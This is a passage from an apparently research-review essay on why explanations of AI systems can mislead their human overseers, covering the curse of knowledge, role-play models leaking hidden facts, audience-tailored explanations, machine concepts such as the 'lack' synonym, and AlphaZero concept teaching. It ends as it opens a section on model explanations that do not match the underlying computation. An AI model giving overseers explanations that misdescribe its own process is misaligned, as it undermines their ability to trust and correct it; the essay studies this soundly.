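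Another 31 Chicago students guessed the Wharton predictions without knowing the 1980 earnings, and showed no consistent bias. The error therefore came from knowing the answer, not from a general difficulty in guessing what other students think.

A report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, suggests how explainers might misjudge what their readers know. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cost it about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would probably cost less the next year. Someone who knows the 1980 figure can see that this lower cost accounts for the rise, and may suppose that any reader would have allowed for it. To a reader without that figure, the acquisition is one detail among many. Similarly, a person who already knows why an AI system went wrong may think that a passing remark in the explanation makes the cause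 obvious.

In a 1990 doctoral experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton found a much larger misjudgement. "Tappers" picked one of 25 well-known songs and knocked its rhythm on a table for a listener, who tried to name the song. Listeners recognised only 3 of 120 songs (2.5 percent), according to an account by Chip and Dan Heath that The Pastor's Workshop excerpts in *Tappers and Listeners*. The Heaths report that the tappers had expected listeners to recognise about half. The listener cannot hear the tune that plays in the tapper's head during the knocking.

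Expertise can make it harder to judge what novices will find difficult. Pamela Hinds reported in 1999 that experts were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this bias did little to help.

The effect is smaller when someone states exactly what the other person does not know. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, adults read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. The participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

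Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave a 34 percent chance that Vicki would look there first, compared with 23 percent among those who knew only that it had moved. The informed group gave a 59 percent chance that she would look first in the blue container, where she believed the violin was, compared with 71 percent in the other group. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, where Vicki had no particular reason to look, made no significant difference.

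*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated the task in seven experiments with about 3,000 people. It measured the effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Birch and Bloom's results imply a d of 0.47 for knowing that the violin was in the red container, but the seven experiments together gave 0.20. In the largest of them, people who knew where the violin was assigned the red container an average probability of 22 percent, compared with 17 percent among people who did not know. The original study, with about 50 people in each group, would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

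Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the task measures only the curse of knowledge. In one experiment, people rated the red container higher even when they knew that the violin was in the purple one, and when the story said nothing about anyone moving it. Still, Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the bias reliably in three further experiments with about 1,300 adults, so the effect seems real, though small.

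The violin story states what Vicki saw and what she missed, whereas a tapper has to imagine hearing the knocks without the tune. That may be why tappers made much larger errors. Explaining an AI system is probably more like tapping, because nobody gives the explainer a list of what the reader has missed. Conversation helps somewhat. The experts on New York in Isaacs and Clark's study quickly adjusted to novices, but they could hear the novices' replies. The Wharton traders and the people guessing in Chicago never spoke to the students whose predictions they had to guess.

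### Whether language models share the bias

Language models have been trained on far more text than any of their readers has read, so they might be expected to suffer especially badly from the curse of knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, a workshop paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *ToM4AI 2026* (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested this by giving models a version of the violin task. The test collected 1,350 answers from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort, and from two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

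GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100 percent whether or not the story revealed where the violin had gone, so it showed no curse of knowledge. The older models made mistakes other than the curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35 percent and spread the rest across the other containers, as if asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43 percent when the story did not reveal the new location and about 77 percent when it did, the reverse of the human pattern.

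Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80 to 85 percent, well above the 59 to 71 percent in Birch and Bloom's study. An explainer that makes this mistake also overrates its readers' reasoning. About half of GPT-5's reasoning texts in this part mentioned published research on such tasks, which suggests that training on that research may partly explain its perfect score.

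The violin task is a direct question about what somebody believes. An explainer has the harder task of taking the reader's beliefs into account while writing about something else. Zhang (2026) tested a similar ability in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*.

In some computer games, a language model speaks for a character. The game's software records the scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, and passes the whole record to the model. The model therefore receives facts the character cannot know. In one of Zhang's scenes, a character overhears two mechanics discussing a mirror hidden in a warehouse, but they are speaking Spanish, which the character does not know. When a companion asks what the mechanics were discussing, the model, speaking as the character, mentions both the mirror and the warehouse.

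A model could occasionally name the right place by luck. Zhang corrects for lucky guesses by giving every scene a twin:

1. Write a scene with a fact that the character cannot perceive. Alex says that the glove is in the church, for example, and the record states that Mira did not hear it.
2. Copy the scene and change only that fact. In the twin, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell.
3. Have the model answer the same question as Mira in both scenes.
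4. Check whether each reply names the object or place from its own scene (the target), and whether it names the object or place from the twin (the foil).
5. Subtract the foil score from the target score and average over all the scenes.

In symbols, with I equal to 1 if the reply names the item and 0 if it does not:

net use = average of [I(target) − I(foil)] × 100 percentage points

A model that always guesses "the church" scores 1 in the glove scene and −1 in the broom scene, so its scores cancel out. A model that names the church in the glove scene and the stairwell in the broom scene scores 1 both times, for a net use of 100 points. Only the speech that Mira did not hear could have led it to answer differently in the two scenes.

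In a separate run, Zhang asked each model, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech in the scene. The answers show whether a model that used a hidden fact did so because it had misread the record.

Zhang ran the main experiment on 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each had at most 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Net use averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know, and 72 for English speech the character could not hear. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, the models named the hidden fact in only 0.3 percent of replies.

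Most of the models answered the plain question correctly. For speech in an unknown language, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87 percent of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes where the models were right about the character. In one reply, the character says they can't understand the speech and then mentions its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Misreading explains more of the problem with unheard speech, because two of the models often answered that the character had heard it.

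The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models chose between two places for a character to search, switching the hidden fact from one place to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

A model can therefore correctly state what someone knows and still write as if that person knew more. GPT-5's perfect score on the violin task is less reassuring than it looks, because that task tests only whether a model can state what Vicki believes.

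Most of the proprietary models, which people can use but not download, did far better. The first two columns of figures give net use in percentage points when the companion asked directly what had been said. The last two come from another set of scenes with unheard speech. Zhang presented these scenes first in a plain format and then with the main experiment's layout, character description, instructions and question.

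| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, plain format | Unheard speech, changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 | 0.5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71 | 78 | 6 | 67 |
| Average of the 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64 | 97 |

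The averages in the bottom row are higher than 67 and 72 because the latter two figures also cover less direct questions, such as whether the character had caught what was said. When the character could understand the speech, the six proprietary models passed it on in about 99 percent of replies, so they were not simply leaving out all speech.

Model size does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model, did about as badly as the small ones. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at 9 billion. Most proprietary models did well, which suggests that training can teach a model to stay within the limits of what a character knows.

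A model may not apply what it has learned in one format to another. Gemma-4-31B never used unheard speech in the plain format, but its net use rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. A different character description alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68 points. Tests of whether a model takes account of its reader would have to vary the format too, because a person might think two versions of an input are equivalent when the model treats them quite differently.

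Instructions helped only partly. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use of the hidden facts by about 20 points. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive before answering cut it by 65 percent on average, but some models put the hidden facts in the list. Reasoning before replying made little difference for most of the open-weight models.

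The reliable remedy was to keep the hidden facts out of the model's input. Zhang replaced each event that the character could not perceive with what the character could observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Across the open-weight models, this lowered net use from 61 points to zero, and the characters kept using what they were entitled to know. Deleting the events also stopped the leaks, but in a test of four models, the characters then mentioned the observable part of an event in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent when the input described it.

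### From role-play to explanation

Zhang's models went wrong in role-play, which differs from explanation. They said too much by giving characters facts that those characters could not have, whereas an explainer with the curse of knowledge says too little because it assumes the reader already has the facts.

Both failures could have the same cause if models write from everything in their input without tracking who knows which part of it. Some of Zhang's results fit this idea. When the open-weight models wrote the character's line as the author of the scene, they used hidden facts almost as often, at 76 and 81 points, as when they played the character. But the experiments did not test whether the same models leave out things a reader needs.

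Researchers could adapt the twin design to test whether a model has the same fault in explanation as in role-play. The model would receive notes on two hospital managers, one who knows about intensive care and one who does not, and explain the asthma rule to each. A good explainer would always mention intensive care to the manager who does not know about it, and could leave it out for the other. The model would show the fault if it mentioned intensive care equally rarely to both, yet could correctly identify which manager knew about it. The managers would also need to take a prediction test, since an omission does harm only if it leaves them with wrong expectations.

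Even a clear result would apply only to readers whose knowledge someone has written down. Zhang's scenes record what every character can perceive, but there is no such record for overseers.

The remedy does not transfer directly either, because an explainer needs the facts that its reader lacks, while a model can play Mira without knowing more than Mira does. Hiding those facts could at best produce a stand-in for the reader, a second model that is given only what the overseer knows and describes how it interprets the explanation. Some researchers instead compute the explanation from an explicit model of the reader.

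### Explanations written for a stated audience

Other studies test explanations directly by telling a model who the reader is. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall, once each for readers with an elementary school, high school and graduate education. People who did not know the intended level then judged which readers each explanation suited. On 400 questions, the majority judgment of three raters matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The researchers also collected explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and raters placed 79 percent of them at the intended level.

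These errors do not look much like the curse of knowledge. An explainer who overestimates what readers know should write explanations that are too advanced for the least educated. Instead, raters placed most of GPT-4's explanations at high school level, whatever the intended level, and thought some of the graduate explanations were suitable for elementary school.

GPT-4 adjusted its style for different audiences. Its graduate explanations averaged 8.5 sentences and used more uncommon words than its elementary ones, which averaged 4.6 sentences. But much of the writing for all three audiences scored in the high school to college range on a standard readability formula. Joshi and colleagues found similar overlap in three smaller models.

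The web explanations had an advantage because raters could probably recognise their styles, whether or not the content suited the reader. The researchers took graduate explanations from research papers and elementary ones from a forum called Explain Like I'm Five. But the web explanations also did better in a second experiment, in which readers at each education level judged whether explanations helped them. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something they already knew.

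For this experiment, Joshi and colleagues used only GPT-4 explanations that the earlier raters had placed at the right level. The web explanations were still about 20 percent more informative, in relative terms. Among people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level explanation was informative for only 19 percent of questions. An explanation can therefore look right for an audience and still tell them little new. The readers could not ask follow-up questions, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

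The GPT-4 version in that study dates from 2023, but a newer model has also produced mixed results. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain work plans for teams of robots and people on a building site and a farm. Gemini wrote for experts in AI planning, for finance and administrative staff, and for non-experts. Five computer scientists then tried to identify the intended reader of each of 72 explanations. They were right 50 percent of the time for the building site and 62 percent for the farm, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

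Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 37 percent for the building site and 23 percent for the farm. This may be partly because the researchers combined every type of reader with every tone, format and level of detail, so some explanations for non-experts were long and formal and could easily seem meant for someone else.

In a separate survey, 32 people rated an explanation of each plan and then chose the tone, format and level of detail they would prefer. For the building site, the AI experts raised 21 of their 45 ratings after seeing the adapted version and lowered 10. Non-experts raised 16 of 39 and lowered 13, so adaptation helped them only slightly. The four experts in finance and management lowered seven of their 12 ratings, although most of them said the new explanation improved their understanding, which the survey did not test.

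These explanations were all tailored to types of reader, but a misreading often depends on one particular fact. If the hospital manager has a graduate degree and prefers short, informal summaries, an explanation can suit both and still fail to mention intensive care.

A more direct way to test whether a model overrates a reader is to have it predict how well that person will do. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems while using tutoring software. The recordings contained 630 remarks, each followed by an attempt at a step in the problem. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to imitate a novice by producing the next remark and, in separate runs, to estimate the chance that the student would get the next step right.

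When imitating students, who spoke in fragments, the model tended to produce long, orderly reasoning, often with the whole solution. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a step-by-step reconstruction of the problem. Borchers and colleagues compare this to the expert blind spot, the tendency of experts to overlook the misconceptions of beginners and overestimate what beginners already know. They suggest that the model does this because it was trained on solutions written by experts, which leave out hesitation and wrong turns.

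The estimates were also too high. Given only the student's last remark, GPT-4.1 put the chance of success at 69 percent on average, but the students got about 36 percent of the steps right. When the researchers added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the average estimate rose to 83 percent. The problem statement gives the model what it needs to work out the solution, so this looks like the curse of knowledge in the Wharton experiment, where knowing the answer distorted people's guesses about people who didn't know it.

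The evidence comes from only ten students and one subject, and the short prompts included little about how novices think. The results also depended on how the question was asked. When GPT-4.1 was asked only whether the student would succeed, it overestimated success by six points without the extra context and by 20 points with it. A general tendency to overrate students could explain some of the overestimate, but it would not easily explain why the overestimate grew with more context. Borchers and colleagues warn that a tutoring system relying on such estimates could move on to harder material too early, or withdraw help while students still need it.

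## The view that AI systems use concepts people have no words for

A doctor who forgot to mention intensive care could correct the explanation in one sentence, because the hospital manager already knows what intensive care is. Adding a missing fact works only if the listener has the concepts to understand it. Suppose a system sorts pneumonia patients by a pattern in their records that no medical term describes. Anyone explaining the system has to use the nearest familiar word, and readers will understand that word in its usual sense. If AI systems often work this way, explanations can mislead careful readers even when the explainer knows exactly what those readers know.

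### Familiar labels for unfamiliar concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe two overlapping sets, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts a machine has. M∩H contains the concepts they share, H−M those only people have, and M−H those only the machine has. They assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their main example from M−H comes from 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, a top professional. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that some general pattern on the board prompted the move, and that people have not yet identified it.

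Hewitt and colleagues also expect that many concepts that humans and machines seem to share would prove different if anyone looked closely. This matters more for overseers than concepts with no human word, because people can tell when they don't understand an unknown term but have no such warning when a familiar one means something different. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of a text (how positive or negative it was) reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the label is not bad at first glance, but they worry that researchers like to find human-like things in networks, and that a word such as "sentiment" encourages them to assume the rest of the human concept is there too. They would write "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that this is a machine's concept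 and probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet studied.

One of their own experiments shows how such a difference can appear. They trained a new word to stand for the answers that Gemma, one of Google's smaller language models, itself rated highly. Then they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense. A person would expect a bad recipe, but Gemma declined to give one, saying that unsafe recipes were not allowed. The answers Gemma rated lowest were often refusals, so this response fitted the request by Gemma's own standard. However, the new word had only a modest effect on the ratings. Over 50 samples each, "extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" answers 3.2, on a scale where Gemma gave most answers a 4.

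*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found a similar mismatch within ordinary categories. Language models grouped things into broadly the same categories as people, but their internal organisation only modestly matched human judgments of which members are typical. For example, people find a robin more birdlike than a penguin. A model can classify both as birds without representing the robin as more typical, so someone told that the model "recognises birds" may guess wrongly about which birds it will handle well.

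Readers who meet a new word know not to assume an old meaning, but they still have to learn the new one. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. They add that a useful new word must be neither too narrow nor too general, and that the concept must be within reach of what the learner already knows. Short labels work between people who have already agreed on what the labels mean, as partners did when they formed conceptual pacts in the tangram experiments. People would need to establish the meaning of a label for a machine's concept through some comparable process.

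### Whether the gap will close by itself

Hewitt and colleagues first consider the objection that larger models trained on more data will come to share our concepts anyway. Models that could once barely write a paragraph now write poetry and working code, so the overlap has grown. They reply that people will never be able to follow some of the patterns machines respond to, such as meaningless one-word changes to a prompt that drastically change the answer. They also argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since by definition these systems can do things people do not yet know how to do.

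The second half of this reply draws its conclusion too quickly. A chess program might beat every human by calculating further ahead with the same ideas that people use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, gives this objection some support. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Yet the researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network's internal activity.

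In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, which process the board first. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play.

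Supporters of convergence often cite the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises as the claim that networks represent things more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Researchers still disagree about what becomes similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons mixed up whether networks relate the same items to one another with whether they place those items at the same distances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal states of language models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The states scored 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, so models that encode a question similarly may still process it differently.

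All three papers compare networks with other networks, which could agree perfectly with each other and still differ from people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found something close to that for abstract words in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 language models 293 nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into sensory experience, feelings and inner states, social content, and mere word associations, then checked whether the models drew on each category for the same words as people did.

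The best model's correlation with the human answers was about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment with other words, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, perhaps because their training data overlap. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, since a single person would also match the average of many people less closely than a second group would, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

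When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on stated dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to colour or taste, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human figure, and larger models did better. An overseer who checks a model's grasp of a concept by asking about it directly could be too confident, because the model may give human-like ratings and still draw on quite different associations when it writes freely.

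*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) also reports that model size had limited influence on how closely models matched people. The researchers asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two everyday objects was more like a third, then compared the resulting map of 128 objects with one built from millions of human judgments. Models with extra training to follow instructions came significantly closer to people. The largest model had only 42 billion parameters, but if this pattern holds for bigger models, convergence with people depends on how developers train a model, not just on its size.

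### Whether existing words are enough

The other main objection grants that machines have strange concepts but denies that anyone needs new words for them. People often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions, so a good method of translation should be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it might be long and hard to combine with other words. Someone without the word "house" would have to spell out the idea every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

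That reply is a large concession. An overseer making one important decision can tolerate a cumbersome description if it is correct. Conciseness matters more to people who discuss the same system every day.

Some researchers would prefer to map a network's workings in full rather than describe them in words. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this approach could scale to larger models. They note that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still cannot use it to explain the worm.

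A method called *neologism learning* makes it possible to test the argument about words. (A neologism is a newly coined word.) A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used these steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word with no special connection to the intended meaning, such as "accurate".
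2. Freeze everything else in the model.
3. Collect questions that end with "Give me a [new word] answer". Pair each with one answer that has the desired trait, such as being a single sentence, and one ordinary answer.
4. Adjust the numbers in the new embedding until the model favours the answers with the trait.
5. Ask the model in plain English what the word means, or for a list of synonyms.
6. Put the model's description in place of the new word, and measure how far the description alone produces the trait.

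The researchers call step 5 *self-verbalization* and step 6 *plug-in evaluation*. In step 4 they solve

minimise over E: average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where E is the new embedding, x is a question containing the new word, y⁺ is the answer with the trait and y⁻ is the ordinary one. The loss L falls as the model comes to favour y⁺. Because only E changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

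Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma seven such words, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word or description by how much of the distance it covered between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

A score of 100 percent means the answers showed the trait as strongly as the examples did, and a higher score means they showed it more strongly.

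| Trait of the answers | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that ordinary English is enough. But every trait in the table began as a human idea, and the researchers produced the examples by describing each trait to a model in English, so it is not surprising that English could describe the traits again.

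The long descriptions also came partly from Gemini, a stronger model. Gemma answered a twelve-item questionnaire about each new word, and Gemini condensed the answers into a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" trait, Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" in its answers. An overseer could likewise learn what the word does from Gemma's behavior rather than its reports.

The researchers came closer to a concept from outside everyday language when they trained a new word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. That definition fits in one sentence, but it would not help anyone recognise such an answer. Gemma produced answers of this kind 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent of the time with five examples in the prompt. The experiment compared the word only with examples, so it does not show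 how well a written description of what those answers have in common would have worked.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught two new words to Mistral 7B, a small open model. The word for short answers scored 95.5 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for a plain instruction to be brief. The word for answers suited to young schoolchildren scored 69.2 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for a plain instruction.

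*Concept Tokens* (2026) trained new words on written definitions instead of example answers. Negating a word suppressed the behaviour it stood for, so the words combined with ordinary grammar, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had hoped. In a language-teaching task, putting all the definitions in the prompt enforced the behaviour more strongly than the new word did, but the model then often failed to follow other instructions, such as asking the student a follow-up question. The new words were convenient in these tests, but the experimenters could already express their meanings in English.

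### A word that means one thing to people and another to models

The case that best supports the idea of separate machine concepts comes from an informal experiment that Hewitt and colleagues ran before their main tests. They taught Gemma a new word for one-sentence answers, then asked it for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they followed questions with "Give me a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The examples used for the one-sentence trait in the later tests averaged 1.2 sentences, so on the scale in the table, "lack" covers about 65 percent of the distance from Gemma's usual length to the length of those examples.

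The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word. Its median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they reliably produce the behaviour in models but make little sense to people as descriptions of it.

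In ordinary English, "lack" means that something needed is missing, so an overseer who learned that a system was in "lack" mode would probably expect incomplete or evasive answers. Gemma's description of another new word, the one for wrong answers, used "lack" in this ordinary sense, in the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A reader who understood "lack" in the normal way would thus predict the behaviour that belongs to the other word. The synonym still passes plug-in evaluation, which checks whether a description works on a model, because it does shorten answers. Testing whether the description works on people would require giving it to them and having them predict the model's behaviour.

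The later tests suggest that not every odd word shortens the answers. Asking for "a record answer" left the number of sentences unchanged, while "a statement answer" cut it sharply. The claim that machines in general share the synonym is weaker, because Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and their training may have much in common.

Many of the other odd synonyms may come from the words the experiments started with. The new word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". In both cases Gemma seems to have been describing what was left of the starting word. These synonyms reveal little about a hidden machine concept, though some of them did change Gemma's behaviour slightly.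 "Lack" is harder to explain this way, since the researchers started that experiment from a word they considered empty of meaning.

Park and colleagues got much more sensible synonyms from Mistral. For short answers it offered "brief" and "succinct", and for the schoolchildren's answers "simple" and "childlike". It also invented words, including "Poornessily", which it explained as making things easy to understand for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word itself, which Mistral had seen only in questions, never in answers. An overseer might easily mistake such an error for evidence that the model uses concepts people have no words for.

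### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Unlike these experiments, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) tested whether people can learn a machine's concept. The participants were some of the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues taught them by example, without words, because any description in English would make a new idea more like existing ones.

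They first had to find ideas worth teaching. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions along which the preferred continuation scored higher than the rejected ones:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

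Here v is the concept, zₜ⁺ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps the concept simple by setting most of its entries to zero. In practice the condition needs a small margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy it. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

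To favour advanced ideas, the researchers looked at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. They then put the candidate concepts through two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They dropped any concept it could not learn, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

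The second filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because they could not be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. Passing this filter shows that a concept is rare in the games people have played, though some player may still have thought of it.

One of the surviving concepts involved an early bishop move. The grandmaster put the bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king exposed because the pawn has advanced. White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses the game.

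Players know each part of this plan, and Schut and colleagues can explain it in ordinary chess terms. They found it much harder to say what it shares with the other positions that AlphaZero's network groups under the same concept. They offered a description but warned that it might not capture the whole idea. The study therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether AI systems use concepts people have no words for.

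Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved a new set on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last sets at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle involved. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

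| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Nearly half of the gain came from the first player, who had solved nothing at the start.

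Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, however, their counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

The study had no control group, which is a more serious limitation than its sample size. No grandmaster solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from an easier second set. The players may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for surprising moves.

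The researchers did run a control when they taught concepts to AlphaZero itself. Versions that trained on positions chosen for a concept improved much more than versions that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. An equivalent control for people would show one group of players AlphaZero's continuations in unrelated positions. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

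If the gain is real, it is encouraging for oversight, because choosing AlphaZero's move in a new position is a kind of prediction test. But few overseers have the grandmasters' advantages. These players had spent their lives on chess and could study each position at length, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

### What Go players picked up from machines

Professional Go players have been learning from strong programs for years without any experimenter involved. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 to see whether human play had changed. They measured what they call *tension*, the extent to which the fate of one group of stones depends on what happens to others. Tension is high when players leave many linked fights unresolved.

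Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007. It began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's breakthrough, and then settled at a higher level than before. By this measure, modern professionals play more like Leela Zero, a strong Go program, than earlier professionals did. This similarity does not seem to come from copying simple habits, such as how far to play from the previous move or how often to play next to an opponent's stone.

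Cerioli and colleagues conclude that AI has taught players to manage more complex positions. Their title overstates their evidence, because the rise in complexity began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They note that early programs using a new search method appeared around then, but the study has no comparison group of players who trained without programs, and other changes in professional Go could have contributed. Players also seem to have learned to enter these positions better than to handle them. In games that were still close, human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame, while the programs in the comparison made few mistakes throughout.

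## The view that the explanation does not describe the system's process

The three accounts so far assume that the explanation is true and that the overseer misunderstands it. On the fourth account, the overseer understands the explanation but still forms a false belief. Better communication cannot fix this, because the explanation does not describe how the system worked.

The dispute is mostly about language models. The asthma graph was part of the pneumonia model's own calculation, but a language model's English explanation of its answer is more text that the model has generated, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation. The explanation may be reasoning text, which the model generates before the answer, or a *self-explanation*, which is a statement to the user of why it gave that answer.

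### Causes that the text leaves out

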